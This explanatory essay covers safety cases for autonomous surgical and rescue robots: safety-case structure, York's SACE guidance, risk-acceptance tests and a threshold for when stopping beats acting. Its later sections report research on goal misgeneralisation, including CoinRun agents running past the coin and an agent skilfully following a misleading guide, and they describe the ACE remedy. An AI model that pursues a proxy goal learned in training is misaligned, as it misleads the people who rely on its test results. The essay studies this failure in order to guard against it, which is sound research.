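# Safety cases for autonomous robots in unpredictable, high-stakes settings such as surgery and search and rescue

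## What a safety case is and why unpredictable settings strain it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have relied on safety cases for decades, and developers of self-driving cars now write them too. A safety case is harder to make when a robot acts without a person steering it, in a place nobody can fully describe beforehand. It is harder still when a mistake can kill and stopping can also do harm, as in surgery or the search for people trapped by a disaster.

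*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (Fan, Eagleson and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale example, a two-armed robot built at Johns Hopkins University that sucks up pooled blood and then seals the wound surface with a hook. The hook passes electric current into the tissue to heat it, a technique called electrosurgical coagulation or, loosely, cautery. The team tested the robot on pig spleens outside the body, pumped full of a blood substitute. A supervisor checks and approves the robot's outline of the wound. The robot then moves by itself, although a person at the table still presses the pedal that sends current through the hook. Across seven cuts on a spleen new to the system, the hook treated an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface. It treated at least 97% in four cuts, but only 49% in the worst, after getting stuck in a deeper cut.

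The robot also made a subtler mistake in judging when a tool had touched tissue. It lowers each tool until a camera-based classifier reports contact, and above pooled blood the classifier sometimes did so while the tool was still hovering. Fan and colleagues trace this to the training recordings. The surgeon who supplied many of them approached the blood from the side, already close to the tissue, whereas the robot comes down from above. The classifier had probably learned to associate a tool near pooled blood with contact.

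A hospital that wanted to use this robot on a patient would need more than the 82.9% figure to justify switching it on. That figure comes from seven cuts on one dead organ, and it measures how much surface the hook covered, not whether the bleeding stopped.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a case into three elements. (An assurance case is like a safety case but may concern security or some other property.) The claim states the property the developer wants to establish. The evidence is what the developer knows about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. Most older certification schemes require only evidence. A standard lists the tests and documents, the developer supplies them, and nobody writes down why they suffice.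 This works well for machines that resemble their predecessors but less well for new kinds of machine, because the list reflects what went wrong with the old ones.

The practice grew out of industrial accidents. According to Rushby, the British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its plant designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals rather than prescribe methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, an inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore oil industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, though we can't tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of the fall was due to safety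 cases.

The explicit argument was added to safety cases later, because of computers. In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system depended on computers, and the engineers had no good way to fit these into a narrative about the plant. So they began to require an argument linking evidence to goals. Even then, reviewers often had to extract the argument from long prose.

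Goal Structuring Notation, which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, is the standard way of drawing such arguments so that nobody has to dig. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls claims "goals" and references to evidence "solutions". A "strategy" describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. The diagram also records the context in which a goal holds and the assumptions on which it rests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats the claim tree as a simplified version of the same technique. An invented tree for the spleen robot might run as follows:

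- Goal: the robot is safe enough to seal shallow spleen wounds under a surgeon's supervision.
  - Context: cuts up to 3 cm deep, in an operating theatre, with a surgeon at the bedside.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard in turn, a hazard being a state or event that can lead to harm.
  - Assumption: the team has found every credible hazard.
  - Sub-goal: the hook does not burn healthy tissue. Solution: measurements of stray burns in bench trials.
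  - Sub-goal: the robot detects correctly when a tool touches tissue. Solution: test results for the contact classifier.
  - Sub-goal: if the robot stops, the surgeon can control the bleeding in time. Solution: timed drills with the theatre team.

This layout makes the weak points fairly easy to find. On one cut the hook scarred tissue on its way out of the wound, partly because of how the person timed the pedal, so human involvement is a source of error. The contact classifier got a middling score of 0.738 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of its contact reports were right with how many real contacts it caught. Fan and colleagues tested it on recordings held back from the same collection it learned from, in which human operators mostly approached from the side, whereas the sub-goal is about a robot descending from above. A bench trial without a patient cannot supply the timed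 drills.

The standard for the diagram notation warns that using it does not establish the truth of the argument. There is also no agreed test for when an argument is good enough. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles published in 2020, requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" (quoted in Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*). Rushby points out that standards using this sort of language give little guidance on how to judge whether a case meets it. Assessment depends on human judgement, and people tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe.

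An unpredictable setting weakens the assumption in the tree more than any other part. The standard defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement and gives the example that all credible hazards have been identified. A careful team might come close to making that true for a pump in a factory, but it is hard to see how anyone could vouch for it when a robot is crawling into a collapsed building. Rushby argues more generally that the circumstances a system may meet are potentially infinite while the resources for exploring them are finite, so no case can be an absolute guarantee.

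### The York guidance for autonomous systems

The most developed attempt to adapt safety cases to robots of this kind is SACE, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York. Version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026) mainly reworks the verification stage of the 2022 original. SACE covers the robot as a whole, and a companion method called AMLAS covers the parts that use machine learning. The Centre's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance* reports that organisations in several fields, along with regulators and government, use and recommend both. This is a developer's account of its own product, and wide use would not show that the resulting robots are safer.

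SACE has eight stages, which a team repeats as the design changes. The team (1) assures the operating context, meaning what the robot will do, where, and in what scenarios; (2) identifies hazardous scenarios; (3) assures a safe operating concept, which specifies how the robot must behave so that those scenarios do not end in harm; (4) assures the safety requirements that follow from the concept; (5) assures the design at each level of detail; (6) manages hazardous failures that the design may introduce; (7) assures operation outside the intended context; and (8) assures the verification evidence that the system meets its requirements. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument template and adds the resulting argument to the full safety case.

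The main claim of the finished argument is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. SACE supports it with two further claims: the robot is safe enough inside its defined operating context, and it remains safe enough outside it. The boundary depends mainly on the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the robot may act on its own. (SACE calls this the operational domain model, and the car industry calls it the operational design domain.) If a self-driving car's domain excludes flooded roads, for example, a flash flood puts the car outside its domain with no warning.

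The human operator of an ordinary machine handles most such surprises. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) explain that a robot's safety case has to cover them explicitly, because it is unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its domain, and handing control back to a person may be impracticable or even unethical. They contrast today's robots with the Docklands Light Railway in London, which has long run autonomously with a good safety record. The railway's surroundings are predictable because physical barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. A trauma surgeon or a rescue team cannot make their surroundings predictable.

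Conditions inside the boundary can still be unpredictable. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. If the team misses a scenario within the domain, nobody assesses it or puts a safeguard in place. Under SACE, developers should keep this unexamined part of the domain as small as possible and design robots that can adapt safely to what it contains. Both demands are sensible, but a team cannot directly measure how large the unexamined part is.

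One stated limit of SACE is that it assumes an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists. Hawkins and colleagues don't define it because people may tolerate a different level of risk from a robot than from a person doing the same job, and because the robot's new risks have to be weighed against its benefits. Two teams that start with different definitions could therefore follow all eight stages faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same robot.

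Another limit is that SACE covers only work done before deployment and leaves safety management during operation to other guidance. Yet a robot in an unpredictable place will meet many of its most informative situations after release, and Wagner and Carlan argue that an autonomous vehicle's safety case may be valid at approval but become invalid as the world changes. SACE also deals with one robot at a time, so it does not cover the extra problems of rescue robots working as a team.

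### What changes when the controller is learned

A programmed controller follows rules that a person wrote. If one rule halts the robot when the force on the tool passes a certain value, a reviewer can read the rule, question the value and test the robot above and below it. A learned controller gets its behaviour from examples. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the leading approach in robot manipulation, in which developers train a neural network to turn camera images and other sensor readings into movement commands by imitating demonstrations. The network contains no written rule for halting that a reviewer could check. McDermid and colleagues point out that when a machine learns from data, nobody defines its objectives directly. Many robots combine the two approaches. The spleen robot's movements follow programmed rules and limits, but its recognition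 of blood, tools and contact is learned.

Training examples contain regularities that nobody meant to teach. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a case in which a person shows a robot how to do a task on tables whose colours differ slightly. Standard training produces a controller that works on tables of similar colours but fails when the colour is very different. Colour is irrelevant to the task, but nothing in the demonstrations ruled it out as a cue.

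Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses it as $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$. In a simple recognition task, $X$ stands for the inputs, $Y$ for the correct answers, and $P$ for how often each combination occurs. The term applies whether the change is in the starting conditions, the sensors or the way the world responds to the robot's actions, though each would call for a different remedy.

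It also matters when a change occurs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test suite for robot controllers, separates 22 shifts that are present from the start, such as a changed camera view, from 20 that arise during the task, such as an object that moves or a camera that fails. Unexpected bleeding is the second kind. The spleen robot is poorly equipped to handle it, because the system freezes the wound outline and the planned path once the supervisor approves the outline. If the wound then opened further, the planned strokes would not change. Slow image processing also limited Fan and colleagues' testing of the robot with continuously flowing blood.

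Distribution shift concerns whole bodies of data, while an unfamiliar situation is a single occasion unlike those the robot was designed for, trained on or tested in. Neither necessarily coincides with leaving the operating domain. Any sensible domain for the spleen robot would include pooled blood, since removing it is the robot's job. The shift came from the angle of the robot's approach, which was well inside that domain, so a monitor that checked only whether the robot had left the domain would have missed it.

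Misalignment is a different kind of failure, in which a system pursues a goal other than the one its designers or users intended. The spleen robot had the intended goal, to lower the tool to the tissue, but misjudged where the tissue was. A misaligned robot could see the scene accurately and still use its skill for something else. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A safety case therefore needs different evidence for each kind of failure. Better contact detection would address the risk of misjudging the tissue's position, but a high score for skill gives little reassurance about what a robot will use that skill for.

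### Cars, surgery and rescue compared

How hard it is to make a safety case also depends on whether the robot can stop safely. When the spleen robot loses sight of its tools, it pauses for up to three seconds or makes a small probing movement, and then stops. Stopping does no harm in a bench test, but a patient would keep bleeding.

| | Self-driving cars | Surgical robots | Search and rescue robots |
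|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk? | Passengers and other road users | One patient, usually unconscious | Trapped people, rescuers and bystanders |
| How varied are the surroundings? | Very, though roads have rules and markings | The room is controlled, but anatomy and bleeding differ between patients | Extremely, and rubble, smoke or water can shift during the mission |
| Is stopping safe? | Often, but a needless stop can cause a crash | Not if the patient is bleeding or an instrument is holding a bleed | Often for a ground robot itself, but delay can cost a victim's life |
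| Can a person take over in time? | Only if a driver is aboard and ready | Often, but reaching the patient by hand takes time | Only while the communication link holds |

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car at a roundabout that wrongly detects a cyclist and stops, so the vehicle behind runs into it. This is less severe than hitting a real cyclist, but it means that stopping is not always safe for a car.

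In surgery, withdrawing can be worse than staying put, because a robot programmed to retreat whenever it was in doubt could let go of a bleeding vessel. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked a panel of mostly surgeons and their assistants how a team should detach a robot from a patient in a crisis. All 40 people who voted on the point agreed that an arm controlling a bleed should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. This is expert opinion, and the resulting protocol is untested, but it fits the experience reported in *Intraoperative Catastrophes during Robotic Lung Resection*. That paper covers seven major bleeds during operations in which surgeons controlled the robot throughout. In five of them, the team detached the robot and opened the chest. The paper recommends keeping one robotic instrument pressed on the bleeding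 point until the chest is open.

Taking over also takes time, even with everyone in the room. In the simulated emergencies of *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, detaching the robot took about 21 seconds on the widely used da Vinci system and 41 seconds on another. Teams needed 58 seconds on average to begin chest compressions in their first round and 32 seconds by their third, so a safety case that relies on human takeover also relies on training. *Standardising robotic system setup* adds that staff cannot drive the robot's cart away while even one arm remains attached. These findings concern robots under a surgeon's direct control. Someone supervising an autonomous robot would also have to notice the problem and work out what the robot had been doing.

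A rescue robot may be unable either to hand control to an operator or to stop safely. Hawkins and colleagues mention a drone that severe weather blows out to sea and out of contact with its base station. No operator can take over, and landing immediately would put the drone in the water.

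## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A team has to settle what "sufficiently safe" means before the rest of its safety case can support a decision. The choice is partly moral, because engineers can try to estimate how often a robot will hurt someone, but they can't determine from that estimate how often is too often. Regulators and companies mostly use one of four tests, or a mixture.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

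The car industry usually judges safety by the absence of unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

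*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) makes the absence of unreasonable risk the top claim of the safety case at Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Following industry standards, it defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". The developer turns this definition into acceptance criteria with measurable targets, then checks the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, against them.

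This test accepts that no activity is free of risk, and it lets a developer set separate criteria for separate hazards, so a low average crash rate can't offset a vulnerability to hacking. But nobody has written down the societal moral concepts it relies on, and in practice the developer interprets them.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before releasing a new version of its system. They include predicted collision rates, obedience to road rules, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Another criterion covers improper stops and stranded vehicles, so Waymo counts needless stopping as a risk. The paper leaves out the numerical targets. Waymo has described elsewhere how it sets some of them, but outsiders mostly cannot tell how good each result has to be. Waymo combines the twelve results by qualitative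 judgement, because it has no way yet to add such different risks into one figure. An internal Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British safety law, a risk should instead be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the term's meaning to a 1949 court judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner of a workplace weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five staff bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

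This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since a precaution can be compulsory even when it costs more than it is worth. The larger the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before the owner may refuse the precaution.

Limits on individual risk surround this weighing. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) suggests these for the risk of death:

- Above 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk to a worker is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases.
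- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk is unacceptable for members of the public who have it imposed on them in society's wider interest.
- Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for anyone.

HSE treats the figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely decide a case, because most industries keep risks well below them. It is reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the limits.

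This arrangement is attractive because it combines three ideas that work badly alone. Capping each person's risk protects individuals, but it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that but sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost; HSE gives the example of a furniture factory that would have to be as clean as a medicines plant.

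ALARP suits new robots less well. HSE inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, and a new technology may have none. The team then has to compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles, which HSE likens to comparing apples and pears. It is also harder to decide what counts as a sacrifice. The 1949 judgment mentions money, time and trouble, but making a rescue robot more cautious may increase the risk to the person under the rubble. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* addresses part of this problem by deducting any risk that a precaution transfers to other people from the precaution's benefits. The team can only make that deduction if it has estimated how much risk the robot's caution adds for other people.

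### Benefit against risk in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a medical device's risks against its benefits to patients, as it explains in *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019). According to Infection Control Today, the factors include the type, size and duration of each benefit and risk, and how likely a patient is to experience the risk. Reviewers also consider how much risk patients will tolerate, how much they value the treatment, and what alternatives exist. A robot that sometimes burns healthy tissue might therefore be acceptable for a patient with no other option but not for one who needs a routine repair.

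This is the only one of the four tests that includes the benefit from the start. It works best when the same person receives the benefit and bears the risk, as a surgical patient usually does. It transfers poorly to cars, because cyclists bear some of the risk without being passengers. The factors also have no set weights, so two careful reviewers could disagree about how much extra burning a given reduction in blood loss would justify.

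Some devices do not go through this weighing. National Law Review notes that the guidance does not apply to the 510(k) route, under which a maker shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already lawfully on sale. If a surgical robot gained autonomy in small steps, and each version only had to resemble the one before, perhaps nobody would weigh the combined change.

### Which human, or none

The most intuitive test is a comparison with a person doing the same job. According to UN News (2026), the UN regulation also includes this test, requiring an automated vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The test is appealing because society already tolerates human drivers, so nobody has to name an acceptable number of deaths. But drivers differ greatly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, consulted on three standards: a competent and careful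 driver, a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and the average driver. Hawkins and colleagues report that none won a majority.

The UK government has since chosen the careful and competent driver as its safety standard. *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the principles for authorising self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, explains that this is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Part of its evidence that self-driving vehicles can already beat the average is Waymo's low crash rates in the United States. The consultation also describes a demanding Dutch interpretation for lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The British wording is not yet final. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) gave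 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments and expected the principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined to set one because early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results, and because collision figures will be available only after a vehicle has been authorised. It proposes instead to assess how vehicles behave, including how well they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. It believes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers.

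Passing a short test is weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. An examiner can judge a human candidate from a short drive because people who drive well on a test usually have many other skills, such as recognising a child in a strange costume. A learned controller might pass the same test without some of those skills.

Outside driving, the choice of comparator alone can determine whether a robot's risk is judged acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot seriously harms 3 patients in every 100 operations, while an expert surgeon harms 1 and a typical surgeon harms 4. In a remote clinic with no surgeon, 50 in 100 patients would die untreated. The robot is worse than the expert, slightly better than the typical surgeon and far better than no treatment.

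The right comparison is with what would happen if the robot weren't used. For the spleen robot in a large hospital, the alternative is the surgeon already at the table. When a building is too dangerous for people to enter, there may be no rescuer at all, so a robot that reaches even a few victims could be a great improvement.

A safety case that compares the robot with no rescue at all needs evidence that no rescuer would have come, just as it needs evidence about the robot. Such a comparison is easy to claim, but if a crew would have shored up the walls and gone in two hours later, the robot should be compared with a delayed rescue. It could then do net harm by dislodging rubble onto someone who would have survived the wait.

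### When stopping is better than carrying on

The four tests apply to a robot's use as a whole. The robot must also decide how much risk is acceptable many times in one job, whenever it is unsure whether its next action is right. Stopping can also do harm, so the robot needs a way to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of stopping.

A simple rule follows from comparing average harms. Let $p$ be the probability that the planned action is wrong, $H$ the harm if it is wrong, and $S$ the harm that stopping causes. Assume that a correct action does no harm and that stopping costs $S$ either way. Carrying on then causes harm $H$ with probability $p$ and no harm otherwise, which averages $pH$. Stopping causes $S$. So stopping is better when

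$$pH > S, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{S}{H}.$$

Suppose $H = 100$, in arbitrary units. If stopping is nearly harmless, with $S = 2$, the robot should stop whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%. If stopping does more damage, with $S = 20$, it should stop only when that chance exceeds 20%.

| Chance the action is wrong | Average harm of carrying on | Better choice if S = 2 | Better choice if S = 20 |
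|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 5% | 5 | Stop | Carry on |
| 30% | 30 | Stop | Stop |

At 5% doubt, the same robot should stop in one setting and carry on in the other. Copying a cautious threshold from a warehouse robot to a surgical one could therefore make the surgical robot more dangerous. If stopping is worse than the error ($S > H$), the robot should never stop because of such doubt.

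The rule depends on numbers that are hard to get. A robot has only an estimate of $p$, and the detector that supplies it can be wrong. An error in $S$ matters just as much, since overestimating the harm of stopping by a factor of ten raises the threshold by a factor of ten. $S$ also changes during the job. A three-second pause over a slow bleed may do almost no harm, while a ten-minute pause could be fatal. Hawkins and colleagues list more than two choices for a robot with an object in its path: it can carry on, slow down, change course, or stop and wait. The designer can extend the rule to these choices by estimating the average harm of each and picking the one with the least.

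Even perfect estimates would not prevent every injury. If $S = 2$ and the chance of error is 1%, the robot should carry on. Over 1,000 such decisions, it would be wrong about ten times and cause 1,000 units of harm, whereas always stopping would cause 2,000. HSE likewise says that harm will sometimes happen even when the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Irreversible harm is hard to weigh against delay in this way. Setting $H = 100$ for a death and $S = 2$ for a delay makes fifty delays as bad as a death, and many people would reject that trade. HSE moves towards stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, particularly where the consequences could be irreversible. One way to do this here is to give irreversible harm extra weight. Doubling $H$ to 200 while $S$ stays at 2 halves the threshold to 1%. Pausing before a cut, which cannot be undone, also gives the robot or its supervisor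 time to learn more before resuming.

Both arguments for caution assume that stopping is the reversible choice. If the patient may bleed to death while the robot waits, stopping and continuing can both cause irreversible harm, and doubling both $H$ and $S$ leaves the threshold unchanged.

### Who accepts the risk and who bears it

The stopping rule adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. For example, a rescue robot might be able to lift a beam to free one trapped person but risk dropping it on another. The rule sets the same threshold as it would if one person faced both dangers. Most people would want to know whether the second person was already likely to die and whether anyone had asked for their consent.

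People often can't be asked beforehand whether they accept a robot's risks. A patient can usually discuss a planned operation, but not after arriving unconscious from a car crash. A driverless taxi also puts nearby cyclists at risk, though only its passengers chose to ride in it. HSE's limits partly reflect this difference in choice, since the limit is ten times stricter for members of the public exposed to an imposed risk than for workers. Both limits could apply to a rescue robot, with firefighters as workers and residents as members of the public. But these limits are on yearly risk, so they give little guidance for a single emergency in which the victim's life is already in danger.

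Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who bear a risk are often not the people who judge it acceptable. With a self-driving car, the engineers who design and build it judge the risk on behalf of occupants and other road users. Teams following SACE therefore record which risks each group is prepared to bear, and document and communicate the basis for accepting them. This makes the judgement easier to challenge, but it doesn't give road users a say in it.

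Waymo's Safety Board has the same limitation, however conscientious its members are, because the company that gains from a release also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the British scheme, a government minister decides whether to authorise a vehicle and must report every year on how the authorised fleet performs. The public can at least hold the minister to account. Surgery and rescue raise the same problem, because a manufacturer that chose the values of $H$ and $S$ privately could justify almost any threshold. The people at risk, or someone representing them, should therefore help choose those values.

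### The cost of waiting

A demanding standard can lead to deaths if the further testing it requires delays a robot that is already safer than the people it would replace. The UK government makes this argument against holding self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than careful and competent driving, which it expects would delay deployment and its safety benefits.

Delaying a robot that is already safer than people can lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region and robot drivers would kill 80, but regulators wait two years for a version that would kill 70. An extra 40 people die during the wait. The better version prevents 10 more deaths a year than the first, so it takes four years to offset them. If the developer could have released the first version and updated it two years later, waiting had no benefit.

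The calculation depends on knowing the figure of 80 before release. For rare events such as deaths, a developer seldom has enough operating experience to establish it, and if the true figure were 120, delaying release would have saved lives. The argument is therefore much stronger for a system with a long record in similar conditions than for a new one whose safety has only been predicted.

An average can also hide new kinds of harm. Suppose the 100 deaths under human driving were 90 vehicle occupants and 10 pedestrians, and the 80 under robots were 55 occupants and 25 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but two and a half times as many pedestrians would die. Under the British draft principles, which are meant to prevent this, a self-driving vehicle should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Favarò and colleagues likewise look at the risks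 that an automated system may introduce separately from those familiar from human driving.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) faced a similar problem with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, a risk below the level that people often regard as broadly acceptable. Some of those at risk were tenants, often young, whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity even though the average risk was low.

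This suggests releasing robots in stages rather than waiting until they are harmless to everyone, which would never happen. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo limits how many miles a new release may drive, introduces it gradually across the fleet and watches whether it performs as predicted. Some people then benefit early, and an unforeseen fault has fewer chances to hurt anyone before the company finds it. Staged release is harder with a rescue robot, which may work only a few times a year and in a different kind of wreckage each time.

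## When a capable robot pursues the wrong goal

Watching a robot during a staged release shows how often it succeeds, but does not always show what goal it has learned. Suppose a rescue robot finds every dummy in a training yard where all the dummies wear orange overalls. It may have learned to find people or to find orange overalls, and nobody could tell which from its results in the yard. If it had learned to find overalls, it could miss people wearing pyjamas in a collapsed house.

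Finding overalls would be a proxy goal, a goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in training but can lead to different behaviour later. If a robot kept its skill at crossing rubble but used it to reach overalls, that would be goal misgeneralisation.

### The argument from the cost of failure

The high cost of mistakes in surgery, rescue and traffic gives a reason to study misalignment, and the argument has five steps:

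1. A robot in these settings will sometimes meet unfamiliar situations, however carefully its makers prepare.
2. Mistakes in those situations can kill, or do other harm that nobody can undo.
3. What a capable robot does in an unfamiliar situation depends on which goal it learned, as well as on how skilled it is.
4. If the intended goal and a proxy goal call for the same actions in every test, passing the tests gives no evidence about which of them the robot learned.
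5. So anyone who wants to show that such a robot is safe has to work on what it learns to aim at, and not only on how well it performs.

Few people would dispute that unfamiliar situations are unavoidable or that errors in them can be grave. The claim about tests is almost a matter of logic. Suppose the rescue team initially thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that its robot is following the overalls rather than looking for people. Either kind of robot would do equally well in the yard, so a thousand successful trials would make the team more confident in the robot's skill but leave the chance that it has the wrong goal at 1 in 5.

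The claim that behaviour depends on the learned goal needs evidence, because a learned controller might lose its competence in an unfamiliar environment rather than competently pursue the wrong goal. The first clear evidence came from a video game.

### CoinRun and the moved coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so a player can't succeed by memorising a few. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, to play the game. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different actions and an algorithm makes those that lead to reward more likely. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. It practised on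 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but the agent had earned exactly as much for moving right as for getting the coin, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

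A follow-up test shows how hard it can be to identify the proxy. The agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going in all 114 cases, which fits "move right". Yet the part of the same system that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest ratings just before the wall. The two components had learned different proxies from the same rewards, so a reviewer who inspected only one could have predicted the wrong behaviour.

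The team found similar results in mazes. One agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys.

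Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. The researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they had created the problem deliberately, but a team training a rescue robot has thousands of regularities to consider and may never notice the overalls.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition to cover any learning system. On their account, goal misgeneralisation happens when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal. "Capable" means developers could tune the system to do the task well in that setting more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. "Goal" only describes behaviour, so the system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

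They also repeated the CoinRun experiment and tested an agent with the coin made invisible. The agent, which had trained with the coin at the end of the level, scored nearly the same, so it was collecting coins only by bumping into them.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what the designers want. A rescue robot rewarded for each room it entered would have a misspecified goal, since it could rush through rooms without looking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that misgeneralisation can occur even with a perfectly specified goal, and that one system can suffer from both. Checking the reward is therefore necessary, but it cannot rule out misgeneralisation.

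Both research teams argue that pursuing a wrong goal can be worse than losing a skill. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck and scored about zero. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide skilfully. It lost points repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties, and scored lower than it would have by acting at random.

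That reasoning applies only partly to robots in dangerous places. A surgical robot that gets stuck while holding an artery can kill a patient, just as one that competently cuts the wrong tissue can. Wrong goals are a particular concern because a robot with the wrong goal can still pass every test of skill.

These experiments show that a learning system can keep its skill but lose the intended goal, though not how often this happens. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so we can learn little from those examples about how likely it is in practice.

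### The ACE agent

In 2023 a small company in Oxford, Aligned AI, said it had solved the CoinRun problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, whose team included the company's chief executive, Rebecca Gorman, call their method ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". It lets an agent work out the intended goal in new levels without receiving any reward there. It works as follows:

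1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right, and learns which situations earn reward.
2. It explores 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right. It saves images from the first 50 time steps of each but receives no reward.
3. ACE compares the new images with the old rewarded and unrewarded ones. It produces two candidate goals that both fit the original rewards, in effect "go to the right" and "get the coin".
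4. A person looks at two pictures, each showing what success would look like under one candidate, and picks the correct one. Without a person, a "prudent" version of the agent pursues the average of the two goals.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen goal to score itself.

The team then tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins. For comparison, they wrote a baseline that ignores the coin and randomly switches between ways of moving right.

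| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent, no human answer | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

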